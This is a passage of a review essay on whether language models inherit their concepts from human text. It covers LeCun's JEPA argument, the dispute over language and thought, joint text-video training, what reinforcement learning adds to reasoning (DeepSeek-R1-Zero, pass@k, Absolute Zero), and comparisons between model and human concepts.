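Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, explains the same failure differently. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he recalls working on video prediction for at least ten years and his surprise that such a simple method worked so well for text. He attributes this to the finite size of a vocabulary. A network can give each of 100,000 possible next tokens a probability, but it cannot do this for every possible next frame. Even a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. The earlier frames also don't contain enough information to predict much of the detail, such as the exact flutter of each leaf.

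LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an embedding of what comes next instead of the pixels. An encoder turns each observation into an embedding, and a predictor uses the current embedding to predict the next one. Training adjusts both together, so the encoder can drop details that are impossible to predict. But the encoder could also give every observation the same embedding, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. Training therefore has to make the encoder keep as much information as it can.

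He compares this to choosing good variables in science. Seen from Earth, some planets occasionally move backwards across the sky, which makes their paths look complicated. If an astronomer treats Earth as one more planet circling the sun, the backward motion can be explained by Earth overtaking another planet.

Video models should catch up once they stop predicting pixels if LeCun is right, but Levine's argument implies that they will still lack the centuries of human thought that text contains, however well they predict.

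### What a child learns by looking

LeCun also thinks that text leaves out most of what a child learns from the world. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, reports the calculation behind this. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Each eye has roughly a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte a second, so the two eyes together have carried about 10^14 bytes. That is roughly as much as all the text a large language model trains on, which a person would need some 400,000 years to read. According to Brown University (2026), LeCun told an audience there that the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS".

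Byte counts are a poor measure of what a learner can use, though. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* acknowledges this redundancy but describes the visual stream as dense with information about how the world works. The calculation also leaves out what evolution has given a child by birth. Astral Codex Ten describes evolution as the outermost of several optimisation processes that shaped the human brain.

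Evidence from people who lack either sight or language helps in interpreting this calculation. People blind from birth receive none of those 10^14 bytes, yet they reason and talk like anyone else, and the colour study found that they know a good deal about how things look. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language do receive this visual data, but according to Lupyan et al., they struggle with spatial reasoning and with working out what other people believe.

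The comparison suggests that a person's reasoning suffers more from a lack of language than from a lack of sight. It is imperfect, because blind children also learn from touch, sound and their own movements, and deaf children without a sign language miss a lot of conversation and teaching as well as words. The comparison weakens the byte-count argument more than LeCun's general claim that people learn from experience, since sight is only one source of experience.

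### Whether thought depends on language

Lupyan et al. argue that words change how people think, and they cite experiments that varied language while keeping other experience the same. People learn a new category more easily if it has a name, and they find rules harder to learn when something interferes with their use of language. Some people whose language was impaired by a stroke have trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour, a comparison that requires them to attend to one property and ignore the rest.

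The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using brain scans. As Lupyan et al. describe the work, hearing or reading sentences activates a "language network" that includes parts of the left frontal lobe and the anterior temporal lobe, but tasks involving numbers or other people's actions or beliefs do not. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued that language is primarily a tool for communication, not for thought.

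Lupyan et al. reply that two processes can become separate in the brain even though one helped to build the other. As people become expert in the specialised skills of handling speech sounds and grammar, the brain comes to process them in dedicated areas. Scans of adults show where this happens, but not whether the same adults would have acquired the same concepts without ever learning a language. Language models similarly develop specialised circuits for matching verbs to subjects, but this doesn't mean that a model's ability to diagnose patients is independent of language.

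Evidence is mixed on whether understanding other minds depends on language. Adults who lose language through a stroke show no pronounced loss of this ability, as Fedorenko's view would predict, but deaf children without a sign language have difficulty with it. Lupyan et al. suggest that language matters mainly while the ability is developing, because people learn what others think largely from what others tell them. This explains both findings but makes the claim hard to test with adults, and the evidence from children cannot separate the effect of words from the effect of having fewer conversations.

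This dispute matters less for machines than it might seem, because a network can learn from the thoughts people have put into text even if language only communicates thought. In 2024 Kyle Mahowald, Fedorenko and colleagues distinguished a language model's "formal" competence, such as grammar, from its "functional" competence, the ability to use language for other tasks. If thought is separate from language, as Fedorenko argues, learning to predict text should produce fluent writing more readily than good reasoning.

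Lupyan et al. think these models' performance no longer fits that division. They point out that models do better at many tasks when they write out their reasoning first, much as people use inner speech, and that this improvement requires no non-linguistic training. But the strongest reasoning models have also gone through reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show that text prediction was enough.

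### Models as libraries and markets

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to print, markets and bureaucracies, and think it is a mistake to treat them as minds in the making. A market price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, and people can act on it without understanding how the goods are made. A language model similarly summarises what people have written, but loses detail. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with the thousands of earlier applicants whose letters the model summarises.

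This comparison leads to the prediction that models will be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones, because training reduces average error. Suppose one kind of situation makes up 90 per cent of the training examples and another makes up 0.1 per cent. Lowering the error on the common kind by 0.01 lowers the average by 0.009. The error on the rare kind would have to fall by 9 to have the same effect. If the network's capacity is limited, training will use most of it on the common kind.

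Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi write in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that a model may give no sign when a case is unfamiliar.

GPT-4's trouble with rare ciphers fits this prediction well. OpenAI's o1 then closed most of the gap between common and rare tasks. The trade-off is therefore not fixed, because more capacity or a different kind of training can improve both.

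Farrell and colleagues suggest that recombination could let models find many connections between distant fields, including patterns that no individual could see. They think the models lack the ability to perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it and revise them as evidence comes in. Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* traces the idea to Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik, who argued that language models face sharp limits on useful innovation because they have no direct contact with the world. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why a machine could not have these abilities one day, but in 2025 they considered all existing systems very far from having them.

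Farrell and Shalizi also concede that some of the abstractions inside a language model may be "orthogonal to any human concept". This matters for the inheritance account because it means a network can learn entirely from human culture and still divide up the material in ways that no person has, as image networks did when they used faint patterns that people cannot see.

The table lists the gap each argument implies and what would count against it. Lupyan et al. propose their own test. The other entries follow from the arguments, whose proponents might set the threshold elsewhere.

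| Argument | Where gaps should appear | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Levine: language models copied the results of human thought | Skills that nobody wrote down, and learning directly from experience | A model with equally broad abilities that learned only from video or action |
| Lupyan et al.: language supplies abstractions that are hard to invent | Analogies and reasoning about other minds, in machines without language | A language-free network that matches a language-trained one on non-verbal versions of these tasks |
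| Fedorenko and colleagues: thought is separate from language | Reasoning that lags behind fluency, unless training adds more than text prediction | Strong general reasoning from text prediction alone |
| Farrell and colleagues: models summarise and reorganise culture | Rare or new situations, and inventions that have to work in the world | Reliable success on problems unlike anything in the training data |
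| LeCun: text omits most of what experience teaches | Physical understanding, and planning in unfamiliar situations | A text-only model that predicts and plans physical events as well as one that learned from video |

### Training one network on text and video

Researchers usually build systems that handle pictures by starting from a trained language model. If such a system understands a video well, nobody can tell how much of its understanding came from text. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues at Meta and New York University, including LeCun, avoided this problem by training networks from scratch on different mixtures of text, video and captioned pictures. The networks learned to predict the next token of text and to recover pictures and video frames from noisy versions.

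Adding video to the training data barely changed how well networks predicted text. Networks trained on 520 billion tokens of text and an equal amount of video predicted ordinary web text slightly better than networks trained on the text alone, and predicted a less familiar collection of notes slightly worse. The lack of a larger benefit is only weak evidence against LeCun's claim that text omits most of what matters, because predicting web pages seldom requires knowing how a cup falls.

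Language had a clearer benefit for vision. When the amount of visual data was held constant, adding more text always improved the pictures the networks generated. Tong and colleagues think this is probably because the tests had the networks generate pictures from written descriptions, which a network with better language can follow more closely.

The most interesting results concern world models, which predict the state that would follow from the present state of the world and a possible action. A robot can plan by trying many sequences of actions in a world model and choosing the one whose predicted outcome is closest to its goal. Tong and colleagues gave their network four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as text, and trained it to predict the next view. They tested planning by having the system search for eight-step routes that would end at a view matching a target picture.

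Adding 50 billion tokens of robot data to an initial 50 billion improved planning moderately. Adding the same amount of ordinary video instead improved it more, and even plain text helped more than extra robot data. In a further experiment with 200 billion tokens in total, raising the share of robot data above about 1 per cent added almost nothing. The network could also respond to instructions such as "get out of the shadow!", although its robot training had represented movements only as numbers.

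LeCun can cite these results because unlabelled video was the most useful addition and the network learned about movement from general experience. Supporters of inheritance can cite them too, because text helped with a task about moving through space and the network's default image encoder, SigLIP 2, had learned from pictures with written descriptions. Human language therefore shaped how the network represented each frame, even in video without captions. The team also tested encoders trained without language, and raw pixels, but the default encoder gave the best results overall.

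Tong and colleagues also found that the optimal amount of text grew as C^0.53 and the optimal amount of visual data as C^0.63, where C is the available computation. With 100 times the computation, a developer should use about 11 times as much text and 18 times as much visual data. They estimated that the ratio of visual data to text would need to be 51 times higher for a model with a trillion parameters than for one with a billion. A design that sends each token through only a few specialised parts of the network reduced this imbalance.

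Lupyan et al. would expect this, because they describe words as compressed abstractions. A writer has already decided what to mention, whereas a camera records everything in view. LeCun would also expect it, since he thinks most detail in a video is unpredictable and a learner has to discard it.

### What video and world models can do

LeCun's case depends partly on whether predicting embeddings works better than predicting pixels. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared two ways of compressing video before a world model learns from it. The first was trained only to reconstruct the picture faithfully, while the second was also trained to produce a compressed form that was easy to predict. With the second method, both a small and a large world model did better on unfamiliar kinds of video. On familiar video, the small model's results were mixed and the large model's were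 worse. These findings partly support LeCun, since the method helped in situations unlike the training data, which matter most to his argument.

V-JEPA 2, a video model that uses his approach, also has some practical results. The abstract quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reports that after further training on less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video, a version of the model could plan how robot arms in two laboratories should pick up and place objects, even though the researchers had collected no data from those robots. V-JEPA 2 also scored well on questions about videos, but only after researchers connected it to a language model, so those scores partly reflect what the language model learned from text.

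According to The Next Web, LeCun says that the video models at his company, AMI Labs, can already detect impossible events. This does not contradict Lupyan et al., who expect machines without language to do well at the things animals do. Animals also move through space, handle objects and anticipate what will happen next.

Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* that LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study in October 2026 in which a small AI model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. The result counts against the idea that making language models bigger is the best way to give them an accurate picture of the world. It doesn't explain why language models became good at so many different things, which is the question Levine raises.

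Some video models have begun to solve a wider range of problems. *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (2025) reports early success on the tasks in its title and on Raven's matrices, a test in which people look at a grid of shapes, work out the rule that relates them and choose the missing shape. This is close to the relational reasoning that Lupyan et al. expect machines without language to find difficult. However, most video generators learn from clips with written descriptions and take written instructions, so their success cannot show what a machine could do without language. *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* still describes visual models as struggling with general problem-solving and learning from few examples, and proposes video pretraining as a promising remedy.

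Models that combine video with language can also rely too heavily on the language. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) tested models on cooking videos. When the researchers put a video's steps in an unusual order, the models often chose the description of the normal order. When the video was blank, the right response was to decline to choose, but many models described a typical recipe anyway. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right response for about 9 per cent of ten-second blank videos and 1 per cent of 45-second ones. OpenAI's much smaller GPT-5-nano was right about 56 per cent of the time.

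These models were from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current systems. But the models made the type of error that the inheritance account would predict. They were given a video, yet they answered from what people usually write about cooking.

The Next Web's *China quietly won AI video* makes the optimistic argument that a model cannot fake a convincing clip without learning a little about motion and causes. The orbit experiments are a reason for caution, because a network predicted the paths of planets almost perfectly without learning the force that moves them. A video generator could likewise learn what splashing water looks like without learning anything useful for designing a pump.

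Text has also attracted more investment than video. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates virtual worlds for AI agents to learn in, but Quartz describes world models like it as a side bet because the largest investments still go to companies that build language models. OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, in March 2026. Some of the gap that Levine noticed may therefore reflect differences in money and effort, although investors also had good reason to fund the method that was working.

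### Whether people inherit their intelligence too

If a language model's concepts come mainly from human text, that makes it less different from people than it sounds, since hardly any child invents counting either. Lupyan et al. think that human achievements owe less to the power of individual minds than to language and the rest of culture. Farrell and Shalizi use the economist Brad DeLong's phrase "anthology intelligence" for what people can do when institutions let them use the accumulated knowledge of others. Most human thinking would not count as intelligence if relying on inherited concepts disqualified it.

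Farrell and colleagues agree that people depend on culture, but add that imitating others would be pointless if nobody ever innovated. Somebody had to invent number words before anyone could inherit them. This is a fair point about humanity as a whole, but it is a demanding test for an individual. Very few people ever add a lasting concept to their language, so an AI that never did would resemble most of us in that respect.

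An ordinary person still differs from a newly pretrained network in two ways. First, people need much less language. Lupyan et al. acknowledge that language models see orders of magnitude more of it than any human does, so children must get much of what they know from their senses, their own actions or evolution. Second, people can test what others tell them. A child who hears that ice is slippery can step on it, while a network in pretraining can only compare that sentence with other sentences. Reinforcement learning gives a model some chances to test what it has learned, because a program it writes can fail when it runs.

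## Reinforcement learning: new reasoning or better use of what was inherited, 2025 and 2026

During 2025, training against automatic checks became a standard stage in building language models, and the models got much better at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about what this training adds. The models may learn new ways to reason, as AlphaZero learned chess without human games, or they may only become more reliable at using methods they had already absorbed from human text.

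### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI is about to outgrow human data. Only some human text is good enough to improve a strong model, and developers have already used most of it or soon will. Human text also doesn't contain new theorems and inventions. An agent that learns from the results of its own actions produces its own data, and the data improve as the agent does.

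One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by working with proof-checking software. People therefore supplied only about one proof in a thousand, but theirs came first, and we can't tell from the ratio how far AlphaProof would have got without them.

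Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from rewards based on the consequences of their actions, including exam results, resting heart rates and the measured strength of a material. If an expert rates a cake recipe that nobody has baked, a model can learn only what the expert already believes about cakes, but if someone eats the cake and reports whether it was good, a recipe the expert would have rejected can still earn a high reward. If a user asked to get fitter, a separate network would combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a reward, then adjust the mixture if the user was unhappy with the results.

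They also argue from history. A model trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on that of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from one to the other by testing their ideas, which a pure imitator cannot do. This is a good argument that text is not enough for discovery, but a weaker one against starting from text, since Newton also started from what Kepler and others had written.

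Silver and Sutton accept that reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly on closed problems with precise rewards, and that human data gave AI its breadth. They expect the next systems to combine that breadth with AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself.

### Sutton's objection to imitation

Sutton went further in an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton* in September 2025. He said that imitating people who have a model of the world, as language models do, is different from having one. He argued that a language model can predict what a person would say but doesn't predict what will happen as a result of its own words, so it cannot learn from being wrong. He added that it has no goal, and that without a goal no answer is better than any other. Sutton also rejects the common view that pretraining gives a model useful prior knowledge, because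 he considers prior knowledge a first guess at the truth and thinks text prediction includes no truth to guess at.

Patel replied that pretraining lets a model get some answers right, which gives reinforcement learning correct answers to reinforce. He added that the models that reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad did seem to have the goal of solving the problem. Sutton agreed that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he said that mathematics is mostly computation, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world by seeing the consequences of its actions.

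Once a model trains against automatic checks, its answers can be marked right or wrong, so the objection about truth no longer applies to it in mathematics or programming. Sutton's prediction that human knowledge will eventually hold a system back still stands. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle but has always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because researchers get locked into it. AlphaGo Master, which started from human games and lost heavily to AlphaGo Zero, fits this pattern. In 2025 nobody could make the same comparison for general abilities, because every broadly capable system had started from human text.

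The two also disagreed about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so young hunters have to imitate their elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be close to understanding human intelligence. Lupyan et al. credit language and culture with most of what people achieve, which is nearly the opposite view.

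### Karpathy's ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, accepted much of Sutton's description of language models in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), but not his conclusion. He thinks neither AlphaZero nor animals prove that a machine could learn everything from experience. In his view, Go is too simple and closed to tell us much about the real world, and animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't do this if it began by moving its muscles at random, so evolution must have built in most of the skill.

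Developers cannot rerun evolution, so they pretrain models on data from the internet instead. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to set billions of parameters well enough for trial and error to begin.

Karpathy sees language models as a different kind of mind. He compares them to ghosts, imperfect replicas distilled from human documents. People also shape every later stage of training, including the example conversations and the mixture of reinforcement-learning tasks. In a spoken version of the argument, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he says that models are unlike animals because developers train them by imitation, not evolution. Further training might make the models more like animals, or they might remain as different from animals as planes are from birds. Karpathy says he holds these views with "double digit percent uncertainty".

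Karpathy's ghost comparison combines two of the three accounts. He says language models get their content from people, as in the inheritance account. But no animal learns by imitating billions of documents, so he also places the models at a different point from animals in the space of possible intelligences, as in the new-kind account.

Patel objected that evolution supplies a way of learning, not knowledge, because it has to fit everything into about 3 gigabytes of DNA, as Zvi reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Karpathy agreed that DNA includes learning algorithms, but answered that developers are trying to build useful things, not animals. The sizes support Patel's point. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each would take up more than 200 times as much space as that DNA. A genome can encode how to run, but pretraining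 teaches a model subjects like organic chemistry and French, so it supplies far more human knowledge than evolution, its supposed counterpart.

### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a model that learned to reason at length without studying any example solutions after pretraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped that stage because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3 and repeated the following steps:

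1. The system selected 32 questions with answers that a program could check. A template told the model to write out its reasoning first and then its answer.
2. The model wrote 16 responses to each question.
3. A program scored the responses. A mathematical answer earned 1 if it matched the correct one and 0 if it didn't, and computer code had to pass a set of tests. The model earned a further reward for marking where its reasoning began and ended, but nothing scored the reasoning itself.
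4. The system compared each response with the other responses to the same question. If r is a response's reward, its advantage is A = (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation. Suppose that all 16 responses have the right format and 4 of them are correct. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
5. Training made the tokens in responses with a positive advantage more probable and those in the others less probable. It limited the size of each change and penalised the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself.

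After 10,400 rounds, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 per cent.

The responses also became much longer and included more checking and alternative approaches. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" appeared five to seven times as often. In one response, the model broke off its algebra to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." In a December 2025 review quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy wrote that models trained this way spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning to humans.

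Guo and colleagues present the sudden rise of "wait" after about step 8,000 as a sign that the model was developing by itself. But at step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of a response, and they say that both length and accuracy jumped as a result. At least some of the change therefore followed from an engineering decision.

Before reinforcement learning began, the base model had also been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. This text included so much mathematics and code that, according to Guo and colleagues, the model had been exposed to a significant volume of worked reasoning. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues suggest that the base model could already produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning picked out the good ones and made them more likely.

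The model sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning, probably because the base model's text was mostly in those two languages and the reward did not depend on readability. For R1, the version meant for the public, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this made coding slightly worse and left mathematics about the same. The mixing shows that a model can drift away from how people normally write when it isn't rewarded for readability. But it is weak evidence for a new kind of thinking, because both languages are human and many bilingual people also mix theirs.

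R1's reasoning also sounds more human, but this has little to do with how it thinks. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, and DeepSeek trained R1 on examples of this kind.

### Measuring what a model can do in many attempts

If reinforcement learning only makes good solutions more likely, the base model should be able to find the same solutions when it gets enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, they collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute

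pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong ones. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct attempt, so pass@2 is 1 − 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5.

In an invented example, a base model and a trained model each make 100 attempts at two problems.

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@10 | Average pass@50 |
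|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10 correct | 4 correct | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Trained | 80 correct | 0 correct | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The trained model does much better with one attempt because it nearly always solves problem A, but it never solves problem B. The base model solves B in only 4 of 100 attempts, but a random selection of 50 of those attempts includes at least one success about 94 per cent of the time. The two models are even at around ten attempts, and after that the base model is ahead.

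### What base models could already solve

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models when they compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models with reinforcement learning usually solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its reinforcement-trained version at 128 attempts.

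They also trained a smaller model themselves on 2,000 mathematics problems and measured the percentage it could solve.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

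After the first 150 steps, accuracy kept rising quickly on the training problems but barely rose on new ones. Meanwhile, the number of problems the model could solve when given 256 attempts at each slowly fell.

On AIME, one trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved the same 19 and 4 more. Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's responses, and found that the base model was already likely to write responses of that kind. They conclude that this training doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning.

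The evidence that training narrows a model's range is weaker than the evidence that training fails to widen it. When the team compared six training algorithms, models trained with three of them outscored the base model by less than one percentage point at 256 attempts per problem on new problems.

Lucky guesses could also favour the base model. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, and found at least one sound solution to most of those problems. Results were similar in programming, where a program that passes every test is almost never a lucky guess.

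One of the printed solutions is to a problem that asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The base model's first attempt gave a negative number. Its response included a note that this was impossible, followed by a new attempt, so the model could check its own work before any reinforcement learning. It then reached the right answer, 73, but only because two mistakes cancelled out. It added four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then subtracted 805 instead of 905.

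Yue and colleagues explain their results by comparing language with Go. A program can learn Go from random moves because each position offers at most a few hundred. A language model chooses from many thousands of tokens at every step, so random text would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining makes the search possible by steering the model towards sensible text. But it also keeps the model close to what it has already learned, because anything very different is usually nonsense and earns no reward.

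In their experiments, distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, clearly expanded the model's range. A small model trained on R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. This is also a form of inheritance, but from a machine. We can't tell from this result where R1's methods came from, since R1 had both a much larger base model and a lot of reinforcement learning.

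### Whether more training goes further

A month later, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported the opposite result in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the original had been weak, and on some mathematics tests the range of problems the model could solve didn't grow. The original model had already learned from R1's solutions, so the result is about what reinforcement learning adds to a distilled model, not a base model.

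Length of training and choice of problems may explain much of the disagreement. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial problems so the researchers knew exactly what a model had seen in pretraining. Reinforcement learning increased the range of problems the model could solve in 128 attempts only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the new problems were hard but not out of reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a deliberate order, called a curriculum, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

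DeepSeek's formula shows why the order might matter. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, all 16 attempts in a group will almost always fail. The rewards are then identical, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Training first on easier problems that use some of the same steps could raise the success rate until some attempts at the hard problem succeed and the model can learn from them.

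The base model's range is also hard to treat as a limit, because whether a model "can" solve something depends on how many attempts we allow. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct proof given enough attempts. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.7. It will produce the whole solution about twice in 100 million attempts. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.99, it will succeed about 60 per cent of the time. The model can then solve a problem that was practically impossible for it before, even though training added no new steps.

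Pass@k measures how easily a model reaches an answer, so it cannot distinguish human ideas from new ones. A model that solves problems its base model could not may only be joining familiar steps into longer chains, which is consistent with the inheritance account. And a solution within the base model's range may be one that no person ever wrote, because a base model can also combine what it has read in new ways.

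### Absolute Zero and the human ideas in Python

*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, also removed the human-written problems. A single model invented programming exercises and then tried to solve them. In some, it had to predict a program's output from a given input. In others, it had to find an input that would make a program produce a given output, or write a program that fit examples of inputs and outputs. Software ran the code to check the answers.

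The model also earned a reward for inventing useful exercises. If it solved an exercise in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward was 1 − s, except that exercises it never solved earned nothing. This encouraged it to invent exercises that were difficult but solvable. After this training, the model did better on mathematics as well as programming, although it had practised only on code. A version that started from a model specialised in code improved by about 15 percentage points on mathematics tests.

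The "zero" in the name refers only to the problems used in this final stage. The base models, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, had already been trained on trillions of tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code written by humans. AlphaZero, by contrast, started with random weights.

The exercises also depended on Python, a programming language that people designed to suit human thinking. It comes with lists, functions, loops and text, all of which are ideas that people had to invent. A model that makes up its own Python exercises is therefore still building them from human concepts. A supporter of the convergence account could reply that some of these concepts are not arbitrary, since any learner that repeats a procedure could use something like a loop. A fairer test would give an untrained network a much simpler machine, such as one that can only read, write and move along a row of symbols,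 and see whether the network invented loops and functions.

### Two companies that aim to learn without human data

Silver and Sutton have since started separate companies. *Era of Experience* (2026) reports that Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was said to be around $1 billion, the largest ever for a European start-up at that stage.

Sutton founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they want to build agents that keep learning from their own experience instead of from people. They call synthetic data, the artificial examples that many developers now use in training, "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. When Patel brought up how much a new employee learns on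 the job, Sutton similarly said that the world is so big that nobody could have taught the employee in advance about the particular people and circumstances.

One obstacle to continuous learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new loses much of what it knew before. Sequoia Capital quotes Sutton as calling this "totally curable" with the ideas behind a method called continual backpropagation. Oak Lab's long-term target is a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses.

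Large investments and ambitious targets are not evidence about where concepts come from. Evidence against the inheritance account would require one of these companies to build an agent that could handle many kinds of unfamiliar problem without ever training on human text. Even then, people would have chosen the agent's rewards and environment, and some of its experience might come from talking to people. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience but people are part of that experience.

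Such a test could also be slow. A program can play millions of games of Go in a few days, but Silver and Sutton point out that an agent in the physical world has to wait for the results of its actions. They give the example of a new drug, which would still need trials in patients even if an AI had designed it overnight.

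## Comparing language models with human minds and brains, 2025 and 2026

Nobody has yet built a broadly capable agent without human text, so researchers have to study existing models, all of which learned from people. In 2025 and 2026, they compared these models with people's concepts, answers in psychology experiments, reasoning steps, and brains.

A match in one of these respects doesn't guarantee a match in the others. If one child multiplies 25 by 16 on paper and another doubles 25 four times, both get 400, but by different procedures. The neuroscientist David Marr thought that a full account of an information-processing system, such as a brain, has to cover the problem it solves, the steps it takes and the physical parts that carry them out (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). Similar answers are direct evidence only about the problem being solved.

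Imitation also complicates the comparison. A language model learns to continue human text, so it will tend to answer as people do whether or not anything inside it works like a mind. A similarity is stronger evidence that the model works like a mind when copying could not easily have produced it.

### Concepts

To find out which things people regard as alike, psychologists often show them three objects and ask which is the odd one out. The third object affects how people compare the other two, as *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) illustrates. Given a tomato, milk and a table, people might remove the table, because the other two are food, but if wine replaces the table, they might remove the tomato. A collection of these judgments called THINGS covers 1,854 objects. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*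 (2025) reports that it contains 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people.

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Changde Du and colleagues asked language models such questions, including some models that handle images. They used about 4.7 million of the models' answers to place the 1,854 objects in a space with 66 dimensions. The objects formed clusters similar to those in human judgments, and the researchers could interpret the dimensions.

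*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tests the internal embeddings of Meta's Llama 3 70B. For each set of three objects, the researchers found the two with the most similar representations and counted the third as the model's choice of odd one out. People disagree so often that even a perfect predictor could match only about 68 per cent of their choices, while guessing would match 33 per cent. The model fell short of that ceiling and differed from people on dimensions that depend on how things look.

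Copying human text would produce most of this, since even simple word counts recover groupings of that sort.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,442 words. For the human ratings, 829 people had rated general properties, such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing a word is, and 3,500 people had rated bodily properties. According to *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, the bodily ratings covered all the senses and the five parts of the body that people most often use to act.

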